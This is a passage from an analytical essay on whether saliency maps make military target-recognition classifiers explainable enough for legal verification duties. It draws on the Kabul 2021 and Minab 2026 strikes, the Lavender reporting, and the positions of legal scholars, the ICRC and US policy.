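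A classifier cannot give a score to a category it does not have. A map divides up the score for one label, so it can show what raised the "truck" score but not what would have raised an "ambulance" score if the developer had included that label. Suppose a truck carries a red cross. A network trained to recognise trucks whatever their markings would learn to ignore the emblem, and a faithful map would leave it blank. The operator may take the blank area to mean that nothing there matters, when it means only that the classifier did not use it. A red overlay on the side of the truck could also hide the cross.

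A surrendering crew raises the same problem, since a tank with a white flag or people with raised hands beside it is still a T-72. Passengers are a harder problem because they are hidden from the camera. Voss notes that imagery does not show the inside of objects or buildings and captures only one moment, so an analyst may have to verify the finding again later. Any saliency map computed from the image has the same limits. Radar has a further limit, since a painted emblem barely changes the echo from a steel plate.

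A developer could add categories for emblems and surrender, and a map for the label "medical emblem" might then help an operator find one. But if the detector reported no emblem, that would be good evidence that there was none only if it rarely missed emblems at that distance, angle and resolution. The developer would have to measure this miss rate separately from the accuracy on vehicle types.

A confident and correct label can even lead a soldier to the wrong conclusion. In September 2026, Military Times reported on a congressional hearing that opened with the case of Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004. Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software that labelled the object "machine gun" would have been right, and a faithful saliency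 map would have highlighted the gun.

### Kabul, August 2021, and Minab, February 2026

Two American strikes show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Officials and journalists have not reported that a saliency map played a part in either strike, so the cases illustrate where targeting errors arise but not the effects of saliency maps.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American personnel had followed the car for about eight hours because they believed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, called the strike a mistake that September. In November, the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, attributed it to execution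 errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law of war.

The crew followed the car they meant to follow but misjudged what its driver, Ahmadi, was doing. A vehicle detector would have labelled the Toyota correctly and a good saliency map would have highlighted it, but neither would have revealed anything about him. Under Article 52(2), a private car becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, so the type of vehicle could not justify the decision to strike.

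US forces struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The news outlet Drop Site reported at least 156 deaths, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a transcript of a radio interview, while Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The United States initially denied striking the area, but WBOI reports that the broadcaster NPR has confirmed a preliminary Pentagon finding of American responsibility.

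The Pentagon's full inquiry was still unpublished in October 2026. Its officials intended to hold it back until after the November elections, sources told Bloomberg, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* relates, although a Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. What is known of the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg's reporting, as The New Indian Express summarises it, describes this sequence:

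1. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Walls, separate entrances and a playground later appeared, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military.
2. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
3. Planners had days to assess more than 1,000 targets, with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines and prioritises intelligence.
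4. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout.
5. Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

The software's role is disputed. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. None of the reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself.

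A highlight on the building would have shown the reviewers that a classifier had detected a building. They needed to know that the record was out of date, which requires comparing it with new images. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the September hearing, named detecting changes in imagery as one way AI can help to verify intelligence. A map of the changes, showing the wall and the playground, would have been far more useful than a map of what supported the existing label.

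Article 52(3) names schools among the objects that an attacker in doubt must presume to be civilian. If the reports are right, nobody in the chain of review doubted that the target was military, so the presumption did not help, but the duty to verify still applied. Human Rights Watch argues in *Middle east conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) that the United States appears not to have taken all feasible precautions, and calls for a war crimes investigation. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) that a UN fact-finding mission went further in September and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, citing the failure to verify the target's military status.

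### What lawyers and armed forces want explained

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders cannot easily verify a target if they do not know what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. He also writes that the legality of an action in war often depends on the "veracity" of the explanation given for it. By that reasoning, an explanation has to be faithful. If a saliency map highlights the hull when the score came mostly from the grass, the operator will have a false belief about how the system weighed the information. Sullivan does not discuss saliency maps or how to test an explanation.

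Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, is more sceptical, arguing that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures. Soldiers need to predict when a system will work and when it will not, much as a handler can work with a dog without a full explanation of its behaviour. Explanations may do harm by giving the impression that an explainable system makes few mistakes. The user studies in which heatmaps raised people's agreement with wrong labels support this worry.

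The evidence on radar classifiers supports Wood only in part. If a classifier relies on background clutter, operators' experience with it on one terrain does not prepare them for the next. Someone has to find out beforehand what it relies on, which is a job for the engineers, as Wood would say. Giving operators the engineers' findings could partly meet Sullivan's demand to know the basis of a recommendation.

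Wolf also looks beyond the operator and treats verification with a decision-support system as beginning when someone decides which class of objects is a lawful target. Someone then chooses a classification method and the features it will use, and the system classifies and locates individual objects. Attackers can take precautions at every stage, and each should lower the probability of mistakenly attacking a civilian or civilian object. With a neural network, training selects the features, so a developer may not know what they are. Experiments that swap the clutter around a vehicle would be a precaution at this stage, and saliency maps could suggest which ones to run.

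Sari and the ICRC disagree about who must verify the target of an autonomous weapon, and when. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch, and holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine. Sari replies that when the weapon finds the individual target, the duty to verify continues until it has done so. The legal position is simpler for an operator who approves each strike, because the target is on the screen before the decision.

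In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A saliency map concerns the inputs behind one score, so it explains little about a weapon's effects. A developer would explain them better with test results by terrain, weather and type of vehicle. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* discusses whether test results are enough to "explain" outcomes in law, or whether an opaque system is unacceptable however well it performs in tests.

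American policy leaves more room for a display that only looks informative. Directive 3000.09 of 2023, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It covers weapons that cue targets to an operator as well as fully autonomous ones, and it calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. It also mentions systems being explainable to "relevant personnel", who may be engineers rather than operators. The department's 2020 AI principles include traceability, meaning that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

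An easy-to-read map could satisfy the wording on interfaces even if it barely depends on the trained weights. The principle of traceability is more demanding, because an auditor could ask for randomization test results, but neither text requires the test. Sullivan sees a general retreat from explanation. NATO's first AI strategy named explainability as a principle, but its revised strategy sets no goals for it, and the US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI does not mention it.

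The table applies each position to a map that looks right but does not report what the classifier used.

| Position | What someone should know | Would an unfaithful map do? |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | The information behind a recommendation and its weight | No |
| Wood | When the system works and when it fails | No, and the operator may need no map |
| Wolf | Which measures lower the risk of mistaken attacks | Only if it lowered that risk anyway |
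| ICRC, 2021 | The weapon's effects | No, and a faithful map would not be enough |
| Directive 3000.09 | How to read the interface and judge the use of force | Possibly, on the wording about interfaces |
| AI principles, 2020 | How the technology works and where its data come from | Possibly, unless an auditor tests the maps |

None of these positions requires saliency maps. Where a policy does ask for an explanation, the developer has to choose the method, and the explanation may not be good. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) makes the same point about object detection for target recognition, where explainability depends heavily on the network's architecture, its training data and the context.

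### A map as a precaution and as a record

States commonly understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Showing a map is feasible, since current systems can compute one during a mission. By Wolf's criterion, whether it counts as a step towards verification depends on how it affects the probability of a mistaken attack. A map can meet this criterion if highlights away from the object make operators look again and therefore refuse some attacks that would have hit civilians. A developer would need the comparison between groups of operators with and without maps to know whether this happens.

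The duty to do *everything* feasible also means weighing the map against other checks, such as rerunning the classifier with the vehicle replaced by ground in the image. Information from a different source is better still. In Voss's example, a blurry image leads an analyst to ask for electronic intelligence, which may match an emission from the same coordinates to a known military radar.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an emission comes from 60% of real missile launchers and 1% of the trucks that the software confuses with them. Detecting it would raise the probability that the label is correct from 70% to over 99%, compared with 71% for the highlight. It would also suggest that the vehicle was in military use at that moment. A saliency map computed from the same blurry image cannot provide this evidence, and it is not the additional information or further reconnaissance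 that the ICRC's commentary mentions.

Another danger is that someone records the map as verification. The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the hearing covered by Military Times that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A log entry stating that the operator reviewed the explanation would have the same weakness. In a later inquiry it would look like evidence of a precaution, even if the operator had learned almost nothing from the highlight.

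Wolf's main example shows that a recorded check may verify very little. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender rated residents of Gaza by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and that operators checked only that the person was male before approving a name. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf treats the report as an example, not as an established account. As described, the check could catch an error only if the system had picked a woman. A check that the highlight lies on the vehicle would likewise pass a truck mislabelled "missile launcher".

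A useful log would have separate entries for the type of vehicle, its military use at that time, and the lawfulness of the attack. In each entry, the operator would record the evidence, its source and date, and what finding would have stopped the attack. At Minab, requiring a date for the evidence of military use might have exposed how old the record was. A saliency map could appear only as evidence of the vehicle type, with a note on whether the method had passed a randomization test on that network.

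Joseph Chapa, a former officer who also testified at the hearing, said that complex AI systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation came about. If the system saves the original image, the exact version of the classifier and the settings of the attribution method, investigators can recompute the map and test what the classifier relied on. The coloured overlay alone shows them what the operator saw but not what the classifier used.
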